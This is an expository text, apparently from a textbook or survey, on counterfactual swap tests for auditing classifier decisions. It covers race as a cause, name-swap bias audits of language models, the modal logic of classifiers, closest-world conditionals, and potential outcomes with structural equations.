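The objection has less force against the swap test itself than against some conclusions people draw from it. If a bank's model receives a file with an entry for race, it has a definite output for each value of that entry. If changing the entry changes the output, then the output depends on the entry, whatever race turns out to be. But the auditor can't infer "the effect of race" from this alone, and an unchanged output doesn't show that race made no difference to Nora's chances, because race may already have affected her income, address and credit history.

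Kohler-Hausmann thinks audits can provide evidence of discrimination, because most people agree that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same treatment whatever their race. In her view, the evidence depends on that moral conviction and on knowledge of what race is, not on isolating a single cause.

Mossé and colleagues try to keep a causal account of discrimination while accepting that race is a social construction. They compare race to a color. Suppose a bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson object. Nobody can change the object from red to blue without also changing its exact shade, say from crimson to cyan. We can still say that the redness made the bird peck, because any other change from a red shade to a blue one would have had the same effect. Race, they suggest, relates to names, schooling, ancestry and appearance roughly as red relates to its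 shades. Changing someone's race means changing some of those features, so the fact that race can't change by itself is no objection to the causal account.

The comparison works only if different ways of making the change have similar effects. Replacing "Greg" with "Jamal" on a résumé may affect an employer differently from replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university. If so, "the effect of race" has no single value until somebody decides how to combine the results. Mossé and colleagues accept this. They think that whether race groups the underlying features in a way that explains outcomes is largely an empirical question, and that what should change along with race is partly a moral one. At least the empirical question is easy to investigate with a model, because an auditor can change the name, the university and then both, and see whether the results agree.

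### Name swaps on language models

Mossé and colleagues describe an experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Researchers now run the same experiment on language models, which can process thousands of résumés without taking up employers' time.

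*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) uses 6,006 real job postings and four pairs of invented candidates for each, making 24,024 pairs. The two candidates in a pair have the same education, employment history, age and gender. They differ only in their names, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively white. A single name may also suggest an age or a social class, so auditors use many names. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), for example, uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender.

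The results of such audits have been mixed. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews several. In one, with over 750,000 prompts, recommendations on hiring and pay favored white female-sounding names. In another, with 42 prompt templates, advice from language models disadvantaged names associated with Black women most. But in Vohra and Ravikiran's preregistered audit of hiring, lending and medical triage, none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Asking the model to rank applicants instead of rating them made about as much difference as changing the names.

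That is a reason to distrust a large effect found with only one form of question. But names may still matter, because an average near zero can hide flips in both directions. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found such a reversal in models given explicit race labels instead of names. Some models favored non-white candidates over white ones when a job advertisement used inclusive language, and some disadvantaged them when it stressed cultural fit in coded terms. An audit that pooled the two kinds of advertisement could miss both effects.

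A name swap also leaves the rest of the résumé unchanged, including any wording that hints at the applicant's identity. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* also cites work on nine open-weight models in which the prose of résumés still revealed demographic identity after the researchers had removed identifying details. If a résumé's wording already suggests that the applicant is Black, giving her a white-sounding name creates a mixed signal, and the model may respond differently than it would to a white applicant.

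## Stating the test in modal logic

The clerk's claim about Alice involves two files, but an ordinary logical description covers only one. Propositional logic builds sentences from simple statements using words like "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨). We can use it to describe Alice's file and result:

¬male ∧ employed ∧ ¬owner ∧ center ∧ rejected

This line doesn't specify what the model would do with any other file. Adding the bank's rule, "accepted if and only if employed and either male or an owner", doesn't help if we only evaluate it at Alice's file. An "if and only if" sentence is true when both sides are false, so "accepted if and only if unemployed" is also true of Alice.

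Neither the elementary "if … then" nor any other connective defined by a truth table can express the clerk's claim. "If Alice owned property, the model would accept her" is true, while "if Alice lived outside the center, the model would accept her" is false. Yet both parts of each sentence are false, so a connective that depends only on the truth of its parts would give the two sentences the same truth value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with the singer Janis Joplin, a critic of consumerism. If she were alive today, she would metabolize food, but she would not drive a Mercedes-Benz.

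### Possible worlds and the closest ones

Modal logic evaluates sentences at possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. "Necessarily A" is true if A is true at every world that counts as possible, and "possibly A" is true if A is true at at least one of them.

The simplest modal account, the strict conditional, treats "if A were true, C would be true" as "necessarily, if A then C". This is too strong here. The model rejects unemployed owners, so "necessarily, if Alice owns property, the model accepts her" is false. But the clerk meant an owner who is otherwise like Alice.

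According to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if A were true, C would be true" is true if C is true in all the worlds closest to the actual one where A is true. Adding a condition to the "if" part can therefore reverse the result. For example, the model would accept Alice if she owned property but reject her if she owned property and had no job. Both statements can be true because the closest worlds are different in each case.

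The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) calls this arguably the most popular analysis among philosophers, though some still defend the strict conditional. These defenders point out that such pairs often sound wrong in reverse order. Once someone has raised the possibility that Alice has no job, "if she owned property, the model would accept her" becomes harder to accept. They take this to mean that the conversation changes which worlds count as possible. A tester can avoid the dispute by fixing the set of relevant inputs in advance.

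Three assumptions about closeness matter for models:

- **Centering.** Every world is closer to itself than any other world is. If A is already true, the conditional is therefore true exactly when C is.
- **Uniqueness.** No two worlds are equally close. Stalnaker assumed this, but Lewis didn't. If the model had accepted Alice, would she have been male? Making her male and making her an owner are equally small changes, so on Lewis's account neither "she would have been male" nor "she would not have been male" is true.
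- **The limit assumption.** Worlds can't keep getting closer forever. This holds if there are finitely many inputs, but it can fail for "if her income were above 50,000", since for any such income there is a smaller one that is still above 50,000.

If there is no A-world at all, the conditional counts as true whatever C is.

We can define possible worlds and the closeness between them for a model, which is hard to do for a famine or a war. Asher, Paul and Russell (2020), in *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, treat inputs as the worlds and measure closeness by a distance between inputs. The smallest change to an input that alters the model's output then corresponds to a true counterfactual conditional.

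### A logic for classifiers

Liu and Lorini also use inputs as worlds. The formulas of their language have this grammar:

φ ::= p | t(c) | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | [X]φ

The letter p stands for any yes-or-no feature, such as "owner", and is true if the feature's value is yes. The formula t(c) means the output is c, so t(reject) is true of Alice. We can put "not" in front of any formula and "and" between any two, which is enough to define "or" and the elementary "if … then".

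The formula [X]φ, where X is a finite set of features, means "necessarily φ, with the features in X held equal". A model of the logic is a pair (S, f), where S is a set of inputs and f assigns an output to each. The formula [X]φ is true at an input s if φ is true at every input in S that has the same values as s for the features in X. The formula ⟨X⟩φ, defined as ¬[X]¬φ, is true at s if φ is true at at least one of these inputs.

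All of the following formulas are true at Alice's file if S contains all sixteen possible applicants:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| [male, owner] t(reject) | the model rejects everyone who shares Alice's sex and ownership status |
| ⟨employed, owner, center⟩ t(accept) | someone who shares her job, ownership status and address is accepted |
| [∅] (t(accept) ↔ employed ∧ (male ∨ owner)) | the bank's rule holds for every applicant |

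The symbol ∅ is the empty set. Since [∅] holds no features equal, it covers every input in S, which makes the rule a claim about the whole model and not just about Alice. Holding all four features equal instead leaves only Alice's own file.

People usually describe a counterfactual as holding "other things equal". The operator [X] holds the listed things equal and lets the rest vary, so to change ownership alone we have to list sex, employment and address.

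We can nest operators. The formula [∅](t(accept) → [male, employed, owner] t(accept)), where → is the elementary "if … then", means that no change of address ever turns an acceptance into a rejection. It also means that no change of address turns a rejection into an acceptance, because undoing that change would turn an acceptance into a rejection. The formula therefore covers all eight pairs of applicants who differ only in address. We can also express bias as a formula. If sex and address are the protected features, Alice's rejection is biased because t(reject) ∧ ⟨employed, owner⟩ t(accept) is true at her file.

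### Axioms and complexity

Most of Liu and Lorini's axioms are familiar from other modal logics. The operator [∅] follows the laws of S5, a standard logic of necessity. For example, whatever is true of every input is true of the current one. Another axiom reduces [X] to [∅]. Alice has a job, so at her file [employed]φ is equivalent to [∅](employed → φ). For someone without a job, it is equivalent to [∅](¬employed → φ). The remaining axioms ensure that every input gets exactly one output, and that inputs with the same feature values get the same output.

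Liu and Lorini prove that, for a finite set of features, these axioms and two ordinary rules of inference yield exactly the formulas that are true at every input of every classifier model. With infinitely many features, the last axiom would have to mention all of them, which no finite formula can do. They drop it and prove that the remaining axioms and the rules still yield exactly those formulas that are true at every input of every model. This works because a formula mentions only finitely many features, so if two inputs agree on all of those but get different outputs, we can suppose that they differ in some feature the formula leaves out.

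They also work out how hard it is to decide whether a formula is satisfiable, meaning true at some input of some classifier model.

| | Fixed, finite set of features | Infinitely many features |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas with only [∅] | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| All formulas | polynomial time | NEXPTIME-complete |

NP contains the problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time, while for NEXPTIME the check may take exponential time. Adding [X] accounts for the difference between the two rows. [∅] can express everything that [X] can, but a translation has to cover every combination of values for the features in X, which is over a million cases for twenty features. No fast translation can avoid this in general, because some NEXPTIME problems are provably outside NP.

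The polynomial results are less useful than they sound. They hold because a fixed set of features allows only finitely many classifier models, so a computer can try them all. With four yes-or-no features and two outputs, each of the sixteen inputs is accepted, rejected or absent from S, so there are about 43 million (3¹⁶) models. A fifth feature raises this to nearly 2 × 10¹⁵. Liu and Lorini think their complexity results have practical uses, and plan to use existing logic solvers to search for explanations and biases automatically.

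Checking whether a formula is true of one particular model is easier. But if the formula contains [∅], the check may still require the model's output for every input, and the number of inputs doubles with each additional yes-or-no feature.

### A conditional that adds nothing new

Liu and Lorini measure how close two inputs are by their Hamming distance, which is the number of features on which they differ. Alice and Bob are at distance three. The conditional φ ⇒ ψ is true at an input if ψ is true at all the closest inputs where φ is true.

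We don't need to add this conditional to the language, because we can build it from [X]. To evaluate owner ⇒ t(accept) at Alice's file, we first find how many of her features we can keep while making her an owner. We can't keep all four, since ownership is one of them, but we can keep three, because ⟨male, employed, center⟩ owner is true. We then check that [Y](owner → t(accept)) is true for every set Y of three features. If Y includes ownership, this is trivially true, since every input that matches Alice on Y is a renter. If Y is {male, employed, center}, the only owner who matches Alice on Y is the employed woman who owns property in the center, and the model accepts her, so the conditional is true.

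The full definition does this for every possible number of kept features. Because the conditional is an abbreviation, it adds no expressive power to the language, and the existing axioms already cover it. Most logics of counterfactuals can't define the conditional this way, because their ordering of worlds is specified separately and the other formulas don't describe it. Here, the ordering comes from the features. But the abbreviation is long, since it runs through all the subsets of the features.

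The definition also lets us measure closeness on only some of the features. If we use all of them, the conditional obeys Lewis's preferred logic, but if we use fewer, centering can fail. Suppose we count only ownership. Every other renter is then as close to Alice as she is to herself. Alice is a renter and the model rejects her, but "If Alice were a renter, the model would reject her" is false because the model accepts employed men who rent.

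### The swap test as a formula

The swap test asks whether an input that agrees with x on every feature except p, and has r's value for p, gets a different output. For Alice's ownership, with Bob as the reference input, the formula for a flip is

t(reject) ∧ ⟨male, employed, center⟩ (owner ∧ ¬t(reject))

In general, let c be the output for x, let P be the set of all features other than p, and let l be p if r has the value yes and ¬p if r has the value no. The formula is then

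t(c) ∧ ⟨P⟩ (l ∧ ¬t(c))

This requires a finite set of features, since P has to be finite.

We could also write the test with "every" instead of "some":

t(c) ∧ [P] (l → ¬t(c))

If the swapped input is in S, it is the only input that fits the description, so "some" and "every" are equivalent. But S may leave out impossible inputs such as pregnant men, so if we replace Bob's answer about pregnancy with a pregnant applicant's, no input in S fits the description.

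| Swapped input | "Some" version | "Every" version |
|---|---|---|
| In S, with a different output | true | true |
| In S, with the same output | false | false |
| Missing from S | false | true |

With the "every" version, we would therefore report a flip for a file that S doesn't contain, even though it would be equally true that every such file gets the same output as Bob's. The "some" version is safer, but if it is false, that doesn't prove the output stays the same. To show that, we need ⟨P⟩(l ∧ t(c)), which is true only if the swapped input exists and gets the old output. If neither ⟨P⟩(l ∧ ¬t(c)) nor ⟨P⟩(l ∧ t(c)) is true, the model as described doesn't determine whether the output changes.

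Alice and Bob have the same employment status, so giving Alice Bob's status leaves her file unchanged. The formula ⟨P⟩(l ∧ t(c)) is still true, although this vacuous swap tests nothing. Adding ¬l to the formula excludes such swaps, because it requires x's value to differ from r's.

### Naming the second input

Bob doesn't appear in any of these formulas. We looked at his file, saw that he owns property, and wrote "owner". The logic evaluates a formula at one input at a time, so it has no expression for "the value this feature has in r". With a different reference input, we might have to write a different formula.

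If there are finitely many features, we can describe Bob completely as male ∧ employed ∧ owner ∧ ¬center, which is true at only one input. But this still means copying out his values by hand. A formula that works for any reference input needs a name, r, that is true at exactly one input without describing it. Systems known as hybrid logics have such names. The formula ⟨∅⟩(r ∧ owner) would then mean that the reference applicant owns property, and the flip formula for a rejected applicant would have two cases:

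(⟨∅⟩(r ∧ owner) ∧ ⟨male, employed, center⟩(owner ∧ t(accept))) ∨ (⟨∅⟩(r ∧ ¬owner) ∧ ⟨male, employed, center⟩(¬owner ∧ t(accept)))

Another solution is to evaluate formulas at pairs of inputs, with one set of symbols for the features of x and another for those of r. This would suit an auditor who wants to make claims about all pairs of applicants in the records.

### When the test and the conditional agree

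The clerk would probably say that if Alice owned property, the model would not reject her. This conditional is equivalent to the flip formula when it concerns a single yes-or-no feature and S contains all possible inputs.

To prove it, suppose that r's value for p differs from x's, and let x′ be x with r's value for p. The input x′ is in S, and its distance from x is exactly one. Any other input with r's value for p differs from x in p and at least one other feature, so it is further away. Therefore x′ is the only closest input at which l is true. The conditional l ⇒ ¬t(c) is then true exactly when x′ gets an output other than c, which is the definition of a flip. If the swap is vacuous, the closest input at which l is true is x itself, and both the conditional and the flip formula are false.

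The proof uses only one property of Hamming distance, that x′ is closer to x than any input with the same change and further ones. The result would still hold if we counted a change of sex as ten times as large as a change of address.

### Missing inputs

Liu and Lorini state a similar equivalence between a one-feature contrastive explanation and the conditional for all classifier models, but it can fail when S is incomplete. Suppose S contains only Alice's file. Then the conditional "If Alice owned property, the model would not reject her" is true, because S contains no owners. But ownership isn't a contrastive explanation, because changing it never gives an input in S.

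The conditional can be useful when the gap in S is more realistic. Suppose S contains only the combinations that occur in the town where all housing in the center is for rent, and we use the variant of the bank's model that accepts employed applicants who are either men or owners living in the center. The closest owner to Alice is now an employed woman outside the center, at distance two, and the variant rejects her. So "if Alice owned property, the variant would still reject her" is true, even though the variant accepts the impossible input of an employed woman who owns property in the center. The results differ because leaving out impossible inputs makes Alice's address change along with her ownership status.

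Hamming distance can't always pick the right feature to follow, because it has no information about which features depend on which. Suppose a bank records whether an applicant's debt is high, whether her income is high, and whether her ratio of debt to income is high. Let the ratio be high exactly when debt is high and income is not. Now take an applicant for whom all three are low. If her debt were high, her ratio would be high too, since the bank computes it from the other two entries. But raising her debt and her income, with the ratio still low, also takes two changes. The two inputs are equally close, so the conditional "if her debt were high, her ratio would be high" comes out false. (Equations that compute some variables from others supply the missing direction.)

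### Features with many values

A yes-or-no feature has only one alternative value, so "if it were different" and "if it had r's value" mean the same thing. With three or more values, their meanings differ. For a friend who likes reading, Amgoud and Cooper's rule for choosing an outing picks the cinema on freezing and mild days and the beach on hot ones. On a freezing day, swapping in the value from a hot day changes the output. But "if it were not freezing, the rule would pick something else" is false if hot and mild days are equally close, because the rule still picks the cinema on a mild day. The conditional agrees with the swap test again if we write "if it were hot" instead.

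Liu and Lorini's language has only yes-or-no features, so we have to code temperature as several of them, and the choice of coding affects which counterfactuals are true. One option is to ask separately whether the day is freezing, mild or hot. Moving from freezing to either of the others changes two answers, so mild and hot are equally close to freezing. Another option is to ask whether the day is above freezing and whether it is hot. Moving from freezing to mild now changes one answer, and moving to hot changes two. Mild is therefore closer, and "if it were not freezing, the rule would still pick the cinema" becomes true, even though the rule is the same.

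### Conditionals with "or"

The swap test always uses a specific replacement value, while the "if" part of a conditional can be any formula, including one with "or". For example, (male ∨ owner) ⇒ t(accept) is true at Alice's file because the closest inputs that satisfy the "if" part are a man who rents and a woman who owns, and the model accepts both.

This can mislead when one alternative is further away than the other. "If Alice owned property or were an unemployed man, the model would accept her" is also true, because making her an owner takes one change and making her an unemployed man takes two, so the closest inputs include no unemployed men. But anyone who heard the clerk say this would conclude that the model accepts unemployed men, when it rejects all of them.

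Philosophers disagree about whether that conclusion follows in general. It seems to in some cases. For example, "The light would be on if the left or the right switch were up" seems to imply "The light would be on if the left switch were up." Thomas McKay and Peter van Inwagen offered a counterexample. They imagined that Spain would rather have fought for the Axis than for the Allies in the Second World War, so if it had joined the Allies or the Axis, it would have joined the Axis. It doesn't follow that Spain would have fought for the Axis if it had joined the Allies. A clerk can avoid the problem by writing a separate sentence for each alternative, which also makes each one easy to check by running the model.

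Some formal languages for counterfactuals don't allow "or" in the "if" part. *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (2011) notes that the language Galles and Pearl use for causal models is one of them, and shows that this limitation matters because proving a formula without "or" in its "if" part may still require an axiom that has "or" there.

### Other measures of closeness

Kment's *Counterfactuals and Explanation* explains that philosophers usually think of closeness as a weighting of different respects of similarity. They disagree about the weights. In a well-known objection to Lewis, Kit Fine imagined that President Nixon had a button that would launch a nuclear missile at the Soviet Union. It seems true that if Nixon had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. But a world where a tiny miracle stops the missile looks much more like ours than a world in ruins.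 Lewis replied that approximate resemblance counts for little or nothing. In his ranking, a large region of exact match with our world matters more than avoiding a small miracle.

*Ceteris paribus logic in counterfactual reasoning* (Girard and Triplett, 2016) keeps the ordering of worlds unchanged and attaches to each conditional a list of statements whose truth values must stay as they actually are. If the list includes "a miracle stops the missile", which is actually false, the worlds with the miracle are excluded and the conditional about Nixon is true. If the list also includes "the missile launches", no world remains in which Nixon presses the button, and the conditional is true only because there is no counterexample. The "every" version of the swap formula has the same weakness because it is a conditional with all the other features on its list.

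Closeness can also affect single-feature conditionals about a model if an extra change can bring an input closer. This is possible with some statistical distances, such as the Mahalanobis distance, which is smaller for changes that fit the correlations in the data. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.9 and we measure both in standard deviations. Raising only one of them by one unit gives a squared distance of about 5.3, while raising both by one unit gives about 1.05. The closest input with the new value for one feature therefore has a new value for the other as well, so the conditional no longer describes a single swap.

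The measure matters even more when we start from the output and ask what would have been different. By Hamming distance, if the model had rejected Bob, he would have been unemployed, because losing his job is the only single change that gets him rejected. Liu and Lorini mention another option, comparing the sets of changed features instead of their sizes, so that one input is closer than another only if its changes are a proper subset of the other's. Under this ordering, a rejected Bob might instead be an employed woman who rents, since neither of those two changes is enough alone and losing his job isn't one of them. The closest inputs with a different output now correspond exactly to Bob's contrastive explanations. The drawback is that many pairs of inputs can't be compared, whereas Lewis's ordering ranks every pair.

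### Deriving "male or owner"

Ignatiev and colleagues use the closest-world idea to turn a model's nearest different outcomes into a single formula. We first find the smallest Hamming distance at which any input gets a different output, then list all the inputs at that distance that do. There are four files at distance one from Alice's:

| Change to Alice's file | Output |
|---|---|
| Male | accept |
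| Unemployed | reject |
| Owner | accept |
| Outside the center | reject |

Two of these are accepted, so the smallest distance is one. Writing out both files in full and joining them with "or" gives

(male ∧ employed ∧ ¬owner ∧ center) ∨ (¬male ∧ employed ∧ owner ∧ center)

We can then drop every value that the files share with Alice's. This leaves male in the first bracket and owner in the second, so the explanation is male ∨ owner.

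The short formula is true of many more applicants than the long one, including unemployed men. But the same two inputs are the closest to Alice that satisfy either formula, so the short one works equally well in the conditional (male ∨ owner) ⇒ t(accept). The conditional doesn't mean that being male or an owner guarantees a loan. Outside the conditional, the formula would need to include employment.

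The formula can become very long. When Ignatiev and colleagues listed all the closest inputs for their tree models, the number ranged from 1 to 17,697 in the cases that finished in time, with a median of 19. Shortening such a list as far as possible is also computationally very hard. This is one reason they prefer their conjunctive explanations, which don't require one.

### When the model is only partly known

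So far, we have evaluated formulas as if we knew the whole function f, but the clerk doesn't know it. Liu and Lorini (2022), in *A Logic of "Black Box" Classifier Systems*, represent this ignorance with a set of candidate models compatible with what an observer knows. They evaluate each formula at a pair of an input and a candidate. The operator □I ranges over all inputs and keeps the candidate fixed, while □F ranges over all candidates and keeps the input fixed. So □F φ means that the observer knows φ about this input.

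Suppose the clerk has run the model on all eight employed applicants and on no unemployed ones. The outputs for the eight unemployed applicants could be anything, which leaves 2⁸ = 256 candidates. In all of them, giving Alice property flips her output, so the clerk knows this:

□F (t(reject) ∧ ⟨male, employed, center⟩(owner ∧ t(accept)))

The clerk doesn't know whether taking away Bob's job would flip his output, because it does so in only half of the candidates.

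Knowing why the model rejected Alice can be harder than knowing what would change the result. Under the true rule, her sex and lack of property together guarantee her rejection. The clerk can't be sure of this, because some candidate models accept unemployed women who rent. If her job is added, the set guarantees rejection in every candidate, but it is not minimal under the true rule. No set of features is an abductive explanation in all 256 candidates, so the clerk doesn't know of one, even though the model certainly has one.

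Liu and Lorini show the same thing with the example of an author who submits a paper to a conference. A program accepts or rejects papers according to whether they are significant, original, clear and anonymous. The author knows that the program accepts papers with all four qualities, that it rejects papers that aren't anonymous, and that gaining a quality never turns an acceptance into a rejection. Nineteen programs fit this description. If the program accepts a significant, original and anonymous paper that isn't clear, the reason might be its originality and anonymity, or its significance and anonymity. The author can't know which, but does know that a lack of anonymity is enough for a rejection.

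They also add an operator for learning, which discards every candidate that violates a new piece of information. If the clerk learns that the bank never lends to the unemployed, only one of the 256 candidates remains, so the clerk knows that Alice's sex and lack of property explain her rejection. Running the model on one unemployed applicant is a smaller update of the same kind, which rules out half of the candidates. The clerk would need eight runs to identify the model by testing alone, but only one to find out whether Bob would lose his loan if he lost his job.

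## Stating the test with potential outcomes and structural equations

In modal logic, we work out what the model would do if Alice owned property by finding the closest input in which she does. Statisticians don't search for that input; they just call the result a potential outcome. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) traces the idea to Jerzy Neyman, who used it for agricultural field trials in 1923, and to Donald Rubin, who popularized it in the 1970s.

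A unit is whatever receives a treatment, such as a plot of land or a patient. For a unit u, the potential outcome Yₓ(u) is the value that the variable Y would take if we set the variable X to x. Each unit has a potential outcome for every possible treatment, including those it never receives. The effect of one treatment compared with another is the difference between the unit's potential outcomes under the two treatments. Long subscripts are hard to read, so we can also write Yₓ(u) as Y(u; X = x).

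For the swap test, the units are inputs and the treatments are feature values. If D is the model's decision, the clerk's claim comes to this:

D(Alice) = reject, but D(Alice; owner = yes) = accept

The notation can also mention Bob. If owner(Bob) is the ownership status in Bob's file, the swap is a flip when

D(Alice; owner = owner(Bob)) ≠ D(Alice)

This formula works for any reference input once we replace Bob's name. Liu and Lorini's language evaluates a formula at one input at a time, so we had to copy Bob's value into the formula by hand. Some logics of potential outcomes have the same limitation. David Galles and Judea Pearl wrote the unit inside the formula, but Joseph Halpern, in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, moves it outside, which rules out formulas about two units at once. He considers this an advantage because it is unclear what "or" should mean between statements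 about different units when an intervention can have several results. This problem doesn't arise for a model that gives each file exactly one output.

### One outcome per person, two per file

The bank's archive shows only one decision for each applicant. If we can run the model, we can fill in the other.

| Applicant | As an owner (archive) | As a renter (archive) | As an owner (model run) | As a renter (model run) |
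|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | ? | reject | accept | reject |
| Bob | accept | ? | accept | accept |

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes causal inference as filling in the question marks, which stand for the outcomes we didn't observe. When the units are people, we can't fill them in by observation, because we can't observe the same unit's outcome both with and without treatment. *Causal programming* (2018) quotes the statistician Paul Holland, who called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Treating a patient later doesn't help, because the patient is by then a different unit.

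Statisticians therefore mostly study averages. Suppose an experimenter could randomly assign property ownership in a large group where all sixteen kinds of applicant are equally common. Ownership changes the decision only for employed women, who make up a quarter of the group, so it would raise the acceptance rate by about 25 percentage points. But the experimenter couldn't tell from this average alone whether ownership helped Alice.

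A deterministic model doesn't have this problem, because a copy of Alice's file is the same unit as the original in every respect that could affect the output. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) makes the same point about neural networks, whose output has only one possible value once we fix the input and the intervention. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) notes that in Neyman and Rubin's approach, the analyst has no model from which to derive the missing outcomes. In our case, the tester can derive them from the model being tested.

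Running the model on both inputs avoids the fundamental problem of causal inference only for the model's own outputs. Whether Alice would have repaid the loan remains unknown. A claim about training falls in between. *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (2022) takes the settings used to train a network as the treatment and the network's prediction as the outcome. One can observe both outcomes by training two networks, but with large networks this may take too much compute, and then the fundamental problem returns for practical reasons.

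### What the notation takes for granted

When we write D(Alice; owner = yes), we assume that the expression has exactly one value. This depends on three assumptions.

Consistency means that if X already has the value x for a unit, setting it to x gives the outcome that the unit actually has. As *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) puts it, the outcome must not depend on whether someone observes the treatment or assigns it. For a swap, a file the clerk typed must get the same output as an identical file that an applicant submitted. Consistency would fail if the bank's software stamped each file with the name of the last person to edit it and the model read the stamp. A vacuous swap can reveal a fault like this in the test, although it doesn't show which features matter.

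No interference means that one unit's outcome doesn't depend on the treatment of other units. Suppose the bank has money for one more loan and gives it to the best applicant of the day. Changing Alice to an owner could then make someone else lose the loan, and her result would depend on who else had applied. We could restore the assumption by treating the whole day's applications as one unit. Interference also arises if the model learns from every file it processes, because the first run of a test would then affect the second.

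The third assumption is that a treatment has no hidden versions with different outcomes. Ibeling and Icard discuss the example of aspirin in *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023). "Took aspirin" could mean 300, 400, 500 or 600 milligrams, so a patient's outcome is well defined only if it would be the same at every dose. The bank's form has only one option for owning property. If it distinguished between houses, apartments and land, the model might accept Alice if she owned a house but not if she owned land. The question "Would the model accept Alice if she owned property?" would then have no definite answer. Using Bob as the reference input solves this for a single swap, because we can copy the particular kind of property he owns, but it doesn't justify a general claim about owners.

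### Structural equations

So far, the outcomes are entries in a table. Pearl's framework derives them from equations. In a structural causal model, exogenous variables get their values from outside the model, and each endogenous variable has a function that computes it from other variables. To intervene on X, we replace its function with a constant x and leave the other functions unchanged. The potential outcome Y(u; X = x) is the value of Y when we solve the altered equations with the exogenous variables set to u.

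For the loan example, the exogenous variables are the entries in the submitted file. The endogenous ones are the four features and the decision:

- each feature = the corresponding entry in the file
- decision = accept if employed and (male or owner), otherwise reject

We list each feature separately from its entry because we can intervene only on endogenous variables. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a standard way of treating a neural network as a causal model, in which the inputs are exogenous. Changing a feature would then mean moving to another unit, and we could intervene only on values inside the network. Halpern and Piermont explain in *Subjective Causality* (2024) that whether a variable should be endogenous depends on who is acting. The interest rate should be endogenous for the Federal Reserve, which sets it, but perhaps exogenous for a company that wants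 to borrow. In a swap test, the tester sets the features, so they should be endogenous.

Equations become more useful when features depend on each other. Recall the town where all housing in the center is for rent, and the variant of the bank's model that accepts employed applicants who are either men or owners living in the center. We can give the address its own equation, so that owners live outside the center and everyone else lives where the file says. If V is the variant's decision, then

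V(Alice; owner = yes) = reject

V(Alice; owner = yes, center = yes) = accept

The setting in the first line lets Alice's address change with property ownership, and the one in the second line holds it fixed. In English, "if Alice owned property" could mean either. Equations also help with the bank that records debt, income and their ratio. When we raise an applicant's debt, the Hamming distance doesn't determine whether the ratio or the income should change. If an equation computes the ratio from debt and income, the ratio changes.

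Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, warns that variables in such a model should be separable, meaning that every combination of their values makes sense. A person can't have a high debt, a low income and a low ratio of debt to income, so a model of applicants shouldn't treat the ratio as a variable we can set independently. A model of the form can, because anyone can type any number into any box. Beckers also points out that we can sometimes be sure a causal model leaves nothing out, as with computer programs, including AI systems, because we built them. His account allows equations that involve chance, in which case it gives probabilities instead of single outcomes.

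The test also needs a definition of which real actions count as interventions. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, imagine a conversation in which Sofia predicts what will happen if Omar intervenes on one of two quantities. When the result differs from her prediction, she objects that he must have changed the other quantity too. She accepts the experiment only when the result matches her prediction. This standard is circular, because no experiment could prove her wrong. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that several appealing requirements for what counts as an intervention lead to the same circularity when combined.

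The equation for addresses in the town has this problem. If Alice bought a home and her address didn't change as predicted, a defender of the equation could say that she had done more than buy a home. But with a swap, we can check that only one entry changed by comparing the two files before we run the model.

### Effectiveness, composition and reversibility

Potential outcomes that come from structural equations satisfy three principles if the equations have exactly one solution under every intervention. In the formulas, W = w stands for any other settings, possibly none.

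| Principle | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | X(u; X = x, W = w) = x | owner(Alice; owner = yes) = yes |
| Composition | If Y(u; W = w) = y and Z(u; W = w) = z, then Z(u; W = w, Y = y) = z | employed(Alice) = yes and D(Alice) = reject, so D(Alice; employed = yes) = reject |
| Reversibility | If Y(u; W = w, Z = z) = y and Z(u; W = w, Y = y) = z, then Y(u; W = w) = y | D(Alice; owner = no) = reject and owner(Alice; D = reject) = no, so D(Alice) = reject |

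Effectiveness means that an intervention succeeds in setting its variable. In a clinical trial, some patients don't take the drug their doctors assign them. Ibeling and Icard note that researchers treat this as a sign of badly chosen variables and use separate ones for the drug assigned and the drug taken. A tester would face a similar problem if the bank's software overwrote the ownership entry with data from the land registry. Defining the feature as the value the model reads would solve it.

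Composition means that setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else, so a vacuous swap can't change the output. For example, Alice has a job, so writing "employed" into her file can't change her result. When W is empty, composition reduces to the consistency assumption.

Composition also lets us calculate the output when changing one feature would change others. In the town, Alice would live outside the center if she owned property, so V(Alice; owner = yes) must equal V(Alice; owner = yes, center = no). The bank's model doesn't calculate how owning property would change her address, but we can make both changes in her file and run the model once.

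In the original loan example, the decision depends directly on the features, and no feature depends on another. Every setting of the features therefore produces a definite file, and the decision depends only on that file. Composition then requires only that identical files get identical outputs, which is also one of Liu and Lorini's axioms, and reversibility adds no further requirement. All three principles would hold even if we chose the outputs for the sixteen files by tossing a coin, so we can't use them to determine which rule the bank uses.

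Reversibility matters only when there is feedback. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) notes that without feedback, it follows from composition. Suppose two banks each lend to an applicant if and only if the other does, and at present neither lends. Making either bank lend would make the other lend too. Reversibility would then imply that the first bank already lends, which is false. The two equations have two solutions, both banks lending and neither lending, and reversibility rules out multiple solutions like these.

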